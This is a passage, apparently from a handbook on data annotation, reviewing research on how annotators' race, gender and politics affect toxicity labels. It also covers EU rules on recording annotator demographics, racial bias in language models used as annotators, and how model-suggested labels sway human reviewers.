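The second study included such words and still found that annotators' race had no effect on their ratings of AAE posts. Conservatives rated these posts as more offensive and more racist than liberals did, and this gap in racism ratings was more than twice as large for posts containing the "-a" form of the n-word.

The researchers point out that Black people differ in how they perceive AAE, and that non-Black people increasingly use it on social media. They suggest recruiting annotators who speak AAE or who understand that its expressions are not inherently toxic. This criterion addresses the problem more directly than race does, and a project could check it by asking applicants what a few AAE sentences mean.

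The team also compared its annotators' ratings with scores from Perspective, the toxicity detector from the dialect study. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who had stronger racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the other annotators' ratings. This suggests that a detector can reflect some annotators' attitudes more than others', but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

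### Annotators from the groups under discussion

Another reason to recruit by identity, besides dialect, is that people may be better at judging comments about their own group. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, tested this at Google with three pools: African American annotators, LGBTQ annotators and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from news sites. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

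Every annotator had first passed a 50-question test on recognising toxicity. The team left out ambiguous examples about the two groups so that the test would not determine the answers the study was meant to compare.

The average differences between the pools were small. The odds that the control pool called a comment toxic were 0.957 times those for the LGBTQ pool. If the LGBTQ pool called 20% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 19.3% toxic. The African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool on this question. The differences were larger for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.82 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.71 times those of the African American pool.

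These averages hide disagreements in both directions. Each minority pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments. Four of five control annotators called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, but no LGBTQ annotator did. All five control annotators objected to a sarcastic remark that a man was "not brown enough" to be called a terrorist, but no African American annotator found it toxic. The opposite happened with a comment that made a point of mentioning that a killer was black and the victims white.

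The 12% probably includes many differences due to chance, because each average came from only five people. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, there is a more than 10% chance that the averages of two random groups of five will differ by at least a point. The paper doesn't compare two halves of the same pool, which would have shown how much disagreement to expect without any difference in identity.

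Goyal and colleagues also report that 71% of the comments with high disagreement mentioned one of the two groups, compared with about 49% of those with no disagreement. They recommend recruiting from the relevant group when comments mention it. The 71% figure is less striking given that two-thirds of all the comments mentioned one of the groups. Annotators within each pool may also disagree more about such comments, which would produce more chance differences between pools.

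### What models learned from each pool

Goyal and colleagues then trained one model on each pool's labels. They tested the models on three existing datasets and measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one (0.5 for random guessing).

| Test set | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
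| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

No pool produced the best model on every test. The test labels may themselves be biased, because neither HateCheck nor Civil Comments used annotators recruited from the groups concerned.

A further test on the synthetic sentences, more relevant to discrimination, measured whether a model ranks toxic comments that don't mention a group above harmless comments that do. A model that treats the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity does badly on this test. The model trained on LGBTQ annotators' labels did better than the control model for "queer" and "homosexual", and slightly better for "gay". The model trained on African American annotators' labels did worse than the control for "gay" and "queer" but better for "muslim".

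This is some of the most direct evidence that recruiting by identity can reduce a model's bias, because it concerns the model's errors and not just the labels. It also suggests that labels from one minority do not necessarily reduce bias against another. However, with only one model per pool, some of the differences could come from random variation in training.

### A sample that matches the population

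Recruiting a separate pool for every group soon becomes impractical, so a project might instead recruit each group in proportion to its share of the population. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, did this for POPQUORN, a dataset of 45,000 annotations by 1,484 people recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race. Different people rated how offensive Reddit comments were, rated how polite emails were, answered questions about a text, or rewrote emails more politely.

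The table shows average differences between groups, after accounting for the other characteristics and for the item. The first two tasks used a scale from 1 to 5, and the reading score runs from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Offensiveness | Politeness | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Black compared with Asian annotators | 0.18 | 0.19 | −0.09 |
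| White compared with Asian annotators | −0.10 | 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Aged 60–64 compared with 18–25 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Graduate degree compared with high school | 0.05 (not significant) | −0.14 | 0.06 |

Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points more offensive than white annotators did. This is consistent with the null result for AAE because these were general Reddit comments, and an annotator's background can affect how they judge one kind of text but not another.

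The significance of these differences is doubtful, though. Each of the 262 people who rated offensiveness judged 50 comments, but the analysis, as in the dialect experiment, did not adjust for repeated answers by the same person. A sample of that size that matches the population would include only about 35 Black annotators, so a few unusually strict people could account for much of the difference.

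Pei and Jurgens regard differences on subjective tasks as valid differences in views, not mistakes. In the reading task, however, most questions had a correct answer in the text, and they suggest that the gaps there reflect unequal access to education. A difference between groups can thus come from different opinions or from different opportunities to learn a skill, and the labels alone do not show which. In the CV project, annotators may need the same training before their disagreements can be used to learn about their perspectives.

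Pei and Jurgens also compared their annotators' ratings with the dataset's original offensiveness scores. White annotators' average ratings correlated with these scores at 0.66, and other groups' at about 0.41. The researchers conclude that the original dataset might largely reflect white annotators' views.

The difference may instead come from the number of ratings. Each comment received about nine, and in a sample that matches the US population, perhaps six came from white annotators and one from a Black annotator. An average of six ratings contains less random error than a single rating. With the agreement in this dataset (an alpha of 0.29), averaging six ratings instead of using one would raise a correlation of 0.41 to about 0.64, even if all groups had identical views. Drawing the same number of ratings from each group would give a fairer comparison.

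### Gender and less sensitive tasks

POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings give little reason to expect men and women to label differently in general. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (Biester, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) makes a broader comparison and also gives little reason to expect this. It examined four existing datasets in which annotators had rated the emotions in headlines, the similarity of words, the sentiment of texts, and whether an author believed a statement.

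The team shuffled the labels "male" and "female" among the annotators up to 10,000 times and counted how often a random division produced a larger difference than the real one. The test kept each person's answers together instead of treating them as separate evidence, so one annotator's unusual habits were less likely to be mistaken for a gender difference.

Only the sentiment dataset, with 736 men and 744 women, showed a significant difference between men's and women's ratings. Men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often, while women more often chose neutral or extreme ratings. Men did not agree with other men significantly more than with women, or the reverse, in any of the four datasets.

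In the headline ratings, the men seemed more likely to see no emotion in a headline, but the dataset had only three male and three female annotators. The shuffling test indicated that one or two people with extreme habits could explain the pattern. With so few annotators, a real gender difference would also be almost impossible to detect.

Biester and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found larger effects because they covered hate speech, racism and politics, which relate directly to people's identities. The examples of disagreement in Goyal and colleagues' study fit this explanation. But the link does not always hold, since group differences in the DIVE image ratings persisted after the researchers removed images about gender or race.

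### Why an average does not describe a person

When groups differ on average, individual members may not share their group's typical view. Assuming that they do is called the ecological fallacy. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with AAE. Even if white annotators are more likely on average to call AAE toxic, a particular white annotator may not.

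Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another would call a borderline post offensive. If you guess a person's answer from their group alone, you will be right 55% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin.

Orlikowski and colleagues used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 people to test whether demographic information helps a model predict individual labels. Their basic model had a separate component for each annotator, which learned that person's habits from their earlier labels. A second version added components shared by people of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. In a third, they assigned people to these shared components at random.

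Using the real groups did not significantly improve on the basic model or on random groups. For women, the average F1 score was 62.2 with the basic model, 62.3 with gender added and 62.4 with random groups. The comparison with random groups is useful because a larger model may do better simply by having more parameters.

This result is limited because the team did not test race, and because the models already had other labels from each person, which may have given them any information that the person's group would provide. Predicting the answers of someone who has not labelled anything yet is harder.

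In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested that case on five datasets, including parts of POPQUORN and the DICES chatbot conversations. They trained a language model, Llama 3, to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus an ID number. The ID number let the model learn each person's rating habits without any other information about them.

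When the model had seen an annotator's other labels in training, demographic information helped somewhat and the annotator's ID helped much more. Using both did not help substantially more than using the ID alone. For new annotators, demographics barely improved on the text alone.

These results seem inconsistent, since a real link between demographics and labels should also help with new people. Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators who had a unique combination of characteristics with those who shared a common one, and found that the improvement came mainly from the first group. If a dataset contains only one Hispanic woman aged 40 to 44 with a college degree, that description identifies her. The model had used such descriptions to learn how individual annotators label rather than how demographic groups do.

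Orlikowski and colleagues mention a conflicting 2023 study by Eve Fleisig and others, in which demographics improved predictions and annotator IDs made them worse than using the text alone. They suggest that the datasets or the design of the models might explain the conflict. Still, their own result held across five tasks, so it is unwise to replace an absent group with a model that relies on a demographic description.

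### Why small differences can still matter

A characteristic can be nearly useless for predicting one person's answer and still affect a dataset. In the example above, the groups differ by ten percentage points on borderline posts. Five people from the first group, deciding by majority vote, would call such a post offensive 59% of the time, and five from the second group would do so 41% of the time. Voting almost doubles the difference, so two projects with different annotator pools would produce noticeably different training data.

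Small shifts can also have a large effect on rare classes. Suppose toxicity scores follow a normal distribution and a platform removes posts that score at least two standard deviations above the average, which is 2.3% of them. If another pool's scores are 0.3 standard deviations higher, the same limit removes 4.5%, nearly twice as many. Most statisticians would call that difference in scores small, and it is about the size of the gap between Black and white annotators on anti-Black posts.

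The extra removals are an improvement if the posts are insults that the first pool failed to recognise, but not if they are harmless posts that the second pool misread. A project therefore needs to know which errors each pool makes and whom they affect, as well as whether the pools differ on average.

### Finding the annotators

People who build datasets often can't recruit the pool they want. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) interviewed 30 people from universities and companies who had tried to make fair datasets. One said it was hard to find annotators with diverse backgrounds and beliefs, partly because some countries might prohibit asking about certain personal characteristics.

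According to Zhao and colleagues, some companies that supply annotators refuse to share workers' demographic details or location, so the project cannot tell whether its pool is diverse or which groups disagreed. Even when the information is available, few projects keep it. Biester's team wrote to the creators of 23 datasets, and most of the 16 who replied had not collected or considered collecting annotators' demographics.

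Recruitment alone does not ensure that everyone can contribute equally. *A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (You, Park and colleagues, 2022) examines a South Korean project in which people labelled objects in video clips from a list of 1,763 classes. The 75 annotators in the study included older people and women who had fled North Korea. One of these women could not find "basket" in the list because the class did not exist, but she blamed her knowledge of South Korean vocabulary. The list also classed a soldier's beret as military equipment, while someone from North Korea might label it as a hat.

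Group chats helped annotators resolve such problems by letting them ask questions, which community leaders could pass on to the project manager. The chats may prevent people from silently assuming that the mistake is theirs. They can also lead everyone to adopt the same interpretation, so a project that needs independent views should collect labels before any discussion.

You and colleagues found that older annotators used some classes more often than younger ones. Older annotators chose "plum blossom" 253 times, for example, and younger annotators never chose it. But the annotators saw different clips, and one clip full of plum trees could account for many of those labels. The study also left out one organisation's workers, who included people with developmental disabilities, because their data were unsuitable for the analysis, so the results do not cover the whole of the project's diverse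 workforce.

### Pay and exposure to abuse

Goyal and colleagues treat annotators' experience of belonging to a group as a form of expertise, but projects do not necessarily pay these annotators as experts. The company that supplied annotators for Goyal and colleagues' study promised at least the local minimum wage. Pei and Jurgens paid $12 an hour, the rate Prolific suggested. By contrast, one interviewee in Zhao and colleagues' study had offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour and still struggled to recruit them. Another could not find out exactly what annotators earned because the supplier kept it confidential.

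Recruiting by identity can also mean asking people to read abuse aimed at their own group. Goyal and colleagues tried to limit this by selecting at most 30% of comments from those with a Perspective score above 0.6. They also offered annotators a chat room for support and told them that their identity determined which pool they joined.

The limit depended on the detector's accuracy, which the study's own results gave reason to doubt. All five African American annotators found the comment about the black killer and white victims toxic, but the detector scored it only 0.38, so it did not count towards the 30%. A minority annotator could therefore see more hurtful material than the project intended.

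Requiring ratings from a small group also gives each of its members more work. Suppose a project has 100 annotators, five of them LGBTQ, and collects five ratings for each of 1,000 comments. If one rating per comment must come from an LGBTQ annotator, each of the five has to read 200 comments, while the other 95 annotators read about 42 each. Recruiting more people from the group reduces each person's workload, as does asking for their judgement only where it is likely to matter.

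### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will soon make checking labels for bias a legal duty for some projects. Article 10 sets rules for the data behind high-risk AI systems, which include software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so it would cover the CV project. It would not cover most of the toxicity detectors in these studies, because content moderation is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

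Under Article 10, the company that develops a high-risk system must manage its training and test data, including annotation and labelling, in a way that suits the system's purpose. The company must also examine the data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The article does not require a diverse annotator pool, a particular level of agreement or a warning in the guidelines, so the company can choose its own methods.

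As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new date for the listed high-risk uses, which include recruitment, is 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 10.

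### Recording annotators' ethnicity

The AI Act leaves existing data protection law in place, as the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits organisations from processing data about people's ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation. Age and gender are also personal data, but they are not in this specially protected category.

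The prohibition therefore covers data on political attitudes as well as ethnicity. To repeat Sap's study, a European project would need a legal basis for recording annotators' politics, and probably also their answers about race.

Explicit consent is one exception to the prohibition. In the POPQUORN offensiveness task, over 95% of annotators filled in a questionnaire about their background, which let them decline to answer. But the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and that is doubtful if annotators fear losing work if they refuse, or if the project hires them only after they disclose their ethnicity.

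The AI Act contains another exception, for finding and correcting bias. The original 2024 law included it, and the July 2026 amendments extended it. Article 4a now lets developers of high-risk systems use specially protected data when this is strictly necessary for the bias checks in Article 10. They need appropriate safeguards and must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not work effectively. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection authorities, commenting on the proposal in January 2026, asked for the exception to remain narrow.

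It is unclear how often this would justify recording annotators' ethnicity. In the CV project, a second assessment with the names removed would reveal bias against foreign surnames without any information about the annotators, so an employer might struggle to argue that recording their ethnicity was strictly necessary. The argument is stronger if the employer has found unexplained disagreement between annotators and needs to know whether it is related to their ethnicity.

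Goyal and colleagues' arrangement could let fewer people see such data. The supplier recruited the three pools and knew who belonged to each, while the researchers received annotations under pseudonyms. In the EU, the supplier would still need a legal basis for holding the information. The pseudonyms would not remove every risk, because the researchers would know that everyone in a pool shared a protected characteristic.

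Deleting names is not enough to make a published dataset anonymous. Orlikowski and colleagues' model could identify some annotators from their age, gender, race and education alone. An annotator's coworker who knew those four facts might identify them too, and could then look up how they had judged hundreds of sensitive posts. Publishing broader age groups or leaving out rare combinations lowers this risk, but makes it harder to study small minorities.

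Testing whether applicants understand AAE would avoid the problem, because nobody would have to state their ethnicity. For CVs, a project could similarly look for people who know how foreign degrees compare with Swedish ones.

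## When a language model does the labelling

A project can give its guidelines to a large language model instead of recruiting annotators, but the model may have its own biases. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The models answered yes-or-no questions about texts that differed only in a clue to the writer's race, either dialect or a first name. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may behave differently.

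### The same content in two dialects

For the dialect experiment, Törnberg prepared 15 self-introductions and 20 messages expressing frustration or confrontation, each in Standard American English and in African American English (AAE). The AAE versions had the same content but used features such as "ain't", double negatives and dropped forms of "to be". Using prompts that never mentioned dialect, the models answered 14 questions about the writers of the introductions and judged whether the messages were toxic or angry.

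The table shows some of the gaps, meaning the share of "yes" answers for AAE minus the share for standard English.

| Question | Average gap | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Professional tone | −0.774 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker | −0.688 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable | −0.305 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent | −0.179 | 16 of 19 |
| Attended university | −0.061 | 14 of 19 |
| Angry | +0.153 | 19 of 19 |
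| Toxic | +0.091 | 18 of 19 |

With a gap of −0.774, a model that labels 90% of the standard texts professional would label only about 13% of the AAE texts that way. The most extreme model, Llama 4 Maverick, rated 81% of the standard writers hireable but only 54% of the AAE writers. It also associated 22% of the AAE writers with prison, but none of the standard writers.

The two largest gaps partly depend on what the questions mean. Someone who takes "professional tone" to mean standard English will answer "no" for AAE by definition. The models may have applied a similar definition to "educated speaker", since they were only slightly less likely to label AAE writers as having been to university. The gaps for hiring and prison are harder to excuse, because the writers gave the same information about themselves in both versions.

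The size of the gaps is uncertain. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that testing with artificial AAE, as Törnberg did, understates the bias against real AAE. But Törnberg gave the models texts in batches of ten that mixed the two dialects, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that this kind of direct comparison increases the bias. The gaps might be smaller if a project submitted one text at a time.

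Since nearly all the models were biased in the same direction, a project could not solve the problem by switching models or taking a majority vote among several. The bias also appears in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models were on average 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for AAE texts, and often preferred the mainstream version of a text.

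### The weaker effect of names

In the names experiment, the models read short introductions such as "I enjoy quiet moments at home. Routine suits me fine." and answered 39 questions covering personality, ability, employment and negative stereotypes. Törnberg inserted 200 first names, 40 each for Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic and white people, and compared pairs of texts that differed only in the name.

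These gaps were much smaller. Of 2,964 comparisons with white names, 116 were statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined (an average gap of −0.060) and slightly more aggressive (+0.012). They rated people with Asian names as more intelligent (+0.043) but less likely to be leaders (−0.032).

The names may have been an imprecise signal of group membership. Törnberg chose them partly by using a language model to measure how strongly each was associated with a group, and the Arab list includes Rajesh, Arlene and Alain. But the introductions deliberately contained nothing relevant to the questions, so the name was one of the few clues. A name might matter less in a real CV that lists qualifications.

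For hiring, all 19 models instead favoured Arab names (+0.076 on average) and Black names (+0.031), whereas studies of human employers have found discrimination against minority names. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid this well-known form of bias and have overcorrected. An employer who tested a model only by swapping names might conclude that it was fair to minorities, or even favoured them, and miss the penalty of 0.305 for dialect.

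This matters for the CV project because hiding surnames would not hide how applicants write. A model could still mark down someone who wrote "I work with bookkeeping since four years". However, Törnberg tested only American dialects, not the Swedish of people who learned it as adults.

### Warnings and guidelines for a model

Törnberg did not test whether instructions could reduce these gaps. In the 2019 experiment, human annotators judged AAE tweets less harshly when they knew the dialect and had read that some common expressions were harmless. But in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, models rated matching tweets in the two dialects on 12 traits, and naming the dialect often increased the bias. Training the models to give both versions the same scores looked more promising.

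*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested whether six open models would continue a text in the same dialect. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of them chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Instructions in the prompt raised the share of continuations that matched the dialect by only 2 to 6 percentage points, or 5 to 10 points when the prompt included examples. Directly adjusting the model's internal activations raised it by 18 to 24 points.

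Choosing a continuation is a different task from labelling, so a model that writes more AAE may still misjudge it. When the same models classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral, they gave 15% to 53% of the tweets a different label after translation into standard English. Some of these differences may come from translations that changed the meaning, though three AAE speakers who checked a sample largely agreed that the meaning was the same.

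Törnberg's questions all had only two answers, so having few classes did not prevent the bias either. However, many of the questions were impossible to answer from the text. A description of a quiet evening at home does not show whether someone has been in prison, so the models had little except stereotypes to base their answers on, as did the annotators who had to find snobs in ImageNet. Asking whether a CV lists a bookkeeping certificate would leave less room for stereotypes. Törnberg did not include questions that the text could answer, so whether narrowing the task in this way helps remains untested.

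More detailed guidelines do not reliably help a model. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what percentage of a group would find a comment toxic. They compared four prompts. The first contained only the question, and the next three added a definition, then an explanation of the levels, then examples. The additions mainly moved the estimates up or down, which helped only if it brought them closer to people's actual answers.

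Letting models reason before answering sometimes made their estimates worse. In the reasoning the team inspected, the models tended to shift from estimating what people thought to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity. This turned what Röttger and colleagues call a descriptive task into a prescriptive one.

### Models that speak for a group

A project that can't recruit a diverse pool might ask a model to answer as different kinds of people would. Rastogi and colleagues tried this with a small version of Gemma (four billion parameters) on the images in DIVE, which people from 30 demographic groups had rated for harm. The average correlation between the model's ranking of the images and each group's ranking was 0.02 when the prompt did not mention a group, and 0.23 when they prompted the model to take the group's perspective. Adding examples of ratings made no further difference.

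This apparently large improvement may come from a clearer rating scale rather than the demographic details. All the prompts printed in the paper asked for a score from 0 to 4, but only the demographic ones explained that 0 meant safe and 4 very unsafe. Without that explanation, the model may have used the scale inconsistently, which would bring the correlation close to zero. The improvement was also about the same for every group (0.19 to 0.23), as you would expect if the clearer scale caused it. A better test would explain the scale in every prompt, then check whether the simulated Black annotators match Black people's ratings better than they match white people's.

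Rastogi and colleagues point out that a stronger model might do better. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They used ratings by 971 people of how offensive, polite or intimate texts were, including the offensiveness and politeness ratings from POPQUORN. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the actual distribution of ratings in a group:

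similarity = 1 − (average number of steps the ratings must move) / 4

Suppose half of a group rates a comment 2 and half rates it 3, while the model puts all its probability on 2. Half the probability has to move one step, so the similarity is 1 − 0.5/4, or 0.875.

When the prompt did not mention a group, the models generally matched white and college-educated annotators best, so a model without a demographic prompt is not a neutral annotator. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group helped most "base" models, which have only learned to predict text. But most people use models trained further to follow instructions. When these were told to answer as a Black person, their similarity to Black annotators' ratings fell by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 for offensiveness.

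The models seem to have acted on stereotypes about how groups judge texts. The table compares how far some groups' average ratings really differed from everyone's with how far the instruction moved the instruction-trained models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group and task | Real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
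| Asian annotators, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models exaggerated a real difference in the first case, introduced a false one in the second and went in the wrong direction in the third. Larger models did no better. Each text had only about six ratings in total, so estimates of any one group's views are rough. But Occhipinti and colleagues compared the answers with and without the instruction against the same ratings, and a second measure gave similar results. They conclude that such prompts should not replace recruiting people from the groups concerned.

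### When a model's estimate beats a few people

Amin and colleagues are more optimistic. They used 120 online comments, each rated for toxicity by at least 50 members of the relevant group. For women's judgements, a single estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

This standard is easier to meet than it sounds. Suppose 60% of women would call a comment toxic. As an estimate of that share, one woman's label counts as 0% or 100%, so its average squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², or 0.24. Averaging four women's labels reduces this to 0.06. A model whose estimate was always wrong by 24 percentage points would have about the same error as that average (0.24² ≈ 0.06).

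Adding more women continues to reduce the error, but asking the same model repeatedly hardly helps, because its answers vary little and share a bias that averaging doesn't remove. Combining models from different companies helped slightly. The model's estimate may be the better choice for a project that can afford only three human labels per comment, but probably not for one that can afford 50.

The optimistic result is also compatible with Occhipinti and colleagues' findings. Men and women often give similar ratings, so a model can estimate women's average rating quite well by estimating the average for everyone. Amin and colleagues separately tested how well people and models estimated the differences between men's and non-binary people's views of particular comments, and people did significantly better than most models.

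On the DICES chatbot conversations, the model's error grew as the groups became narrower and was generally larger for minorities. Some of this may be because narrow groups have few annotators in DICES, which makes the averages the model is compared against less reliable.

The handbook recommends a varied pool so that someone will notice a problem, and even an accurate average would not replace that person. If a tenth of a group recognises a stereotype in an image, a model could correctly estimate that 10% would object but still fail to identify the stereotype. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between annotators, also warns that models' judgements show less disagreement than people's.

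### People who check a model's suggestions

A project can keep its annotators and have a model suggest labels for them to check, as the Swedish job-advertisement project did. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara tested how much such suggestions influence people. Their experiment involved 410 annotators and 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people labelled each quote with whichever of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family.

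Some annotators worked without help, while others saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, as text that named AI as the source, or as highlighted answers. The table compares the results with and without suggestions.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between majority labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five annotators had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
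| GPT-4's F1 score, with majority labels as the correct answers | 0.47 | 0.79 (text suggestions) |

GPT-4's measured performance improved even though its labels did not change, because the people checking those labels had adopted many of them. Suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, had a similar effect. Model suggestions can also change what a study concludes. Without suggestions, the theme of basing decisions on data was the rarest personal motive for vaccination, appearing in 4 quotes. With GPT-4's text suggestions, it appeared in 19 and tied for second most common.

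The new labels were not necessarily worse. People who have to consider 20 themes can easily miss one, and a suggestion may remind them of it. The experiment had no independent standard to show how often this happened. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident, and they failed the comprehension checks about as often as the others. They did not work faster, although they spent some of their time answering an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

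### Why requiring corrections discourages them

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 annotators a task with known answers. The annotators saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and had to say whether each figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and included errors on purpose.

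A random half of the annotators also had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure, which made rejecting a figure more work than accepting it. These annotators made significantly fewer corrections. They missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared in an analysis that accounted for annotators' characteristics.

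Accuracy can stay the same or even improve while discrimination gets worse. Suppose a model labels 200 CVs and makes 10 errors, all of them rejections of good applicants with foreign surnames. The invented figures below show what could happen if annotators had to write a justification for every change:

| | No justification | Justification required |
|---|---|---|
| Surname errors that remain | 3 | 5 |
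| Correct labels that annotators wrongly change | 6 | 2 |
| Total errors | 9 | 7 |
| Accuracy | 95.5% | 96.5% |

The requirement improves accuracy but leaves more of the discriminatory errors in place. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of annotators judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones, so that nobody creates extra work for themselves by rejecting a suggestion.

Annotators caught 82% of errors like swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for reporting emissions to spot. If the same is true of text, a reviewer would notice a model's typing mistake more easily than its misreading of an AAE expression. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no meaningful difference, and neither did showing everyone three correct or three incorrect suggestions at the start. The experiment had no group without suggestions, so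 it doesn't show whether the suggestions helped overall.

### One suggestion for the whole pool

Neither experiment measured discrimination, but their results suggest a problem for diverse annotator pools. If all the annotators see the same suggestion first, they share an influence that recruiting a more diverse pool cannot remove.

Suppose half of an annotator pool understands AAE and would correctly call a tweet harmless. With five randomly chosen annotators, the majority is right half the time. Now suppose a model suggests "offensive", and three in five of the annotators who understand AAE accept the suggestion. Only 20% of the pool still says "harmless", and the chance of a correct majority falls to about 6%. The annotators also agree with each other more often, so the project team might think the suggestions had improved the labels.

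A pool that is diverse in age, gender and ethnicity may still trust AI too much. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer errors. The researchers had surveyed the attitudes of fewer than half of the participants. The rest performed like the people with more favourable views of AI.

Showing different annotators suggestions from different models would help only if the models made different mistakes. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better (F1 score 0.62) than either matched people working alone (0.47 and 0.44). They propose showing several alternatives or the model's level of confidence, but tested neither.

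Collecting each annotator's own label before revealing the suggestion is more dependable. The project can then see who changed their answer and in which direction, and it keeps a record of the labels that differed from the suggestion even if most annotators switch to it. Annotators have to label from scratch, which removes any saving from the suggestions, but the project could do this for only a random sample of items. For the CV project, comparing the first and final labels in that sample would show whether the suggestions led annotators to reject more applicants with foreign surnames.
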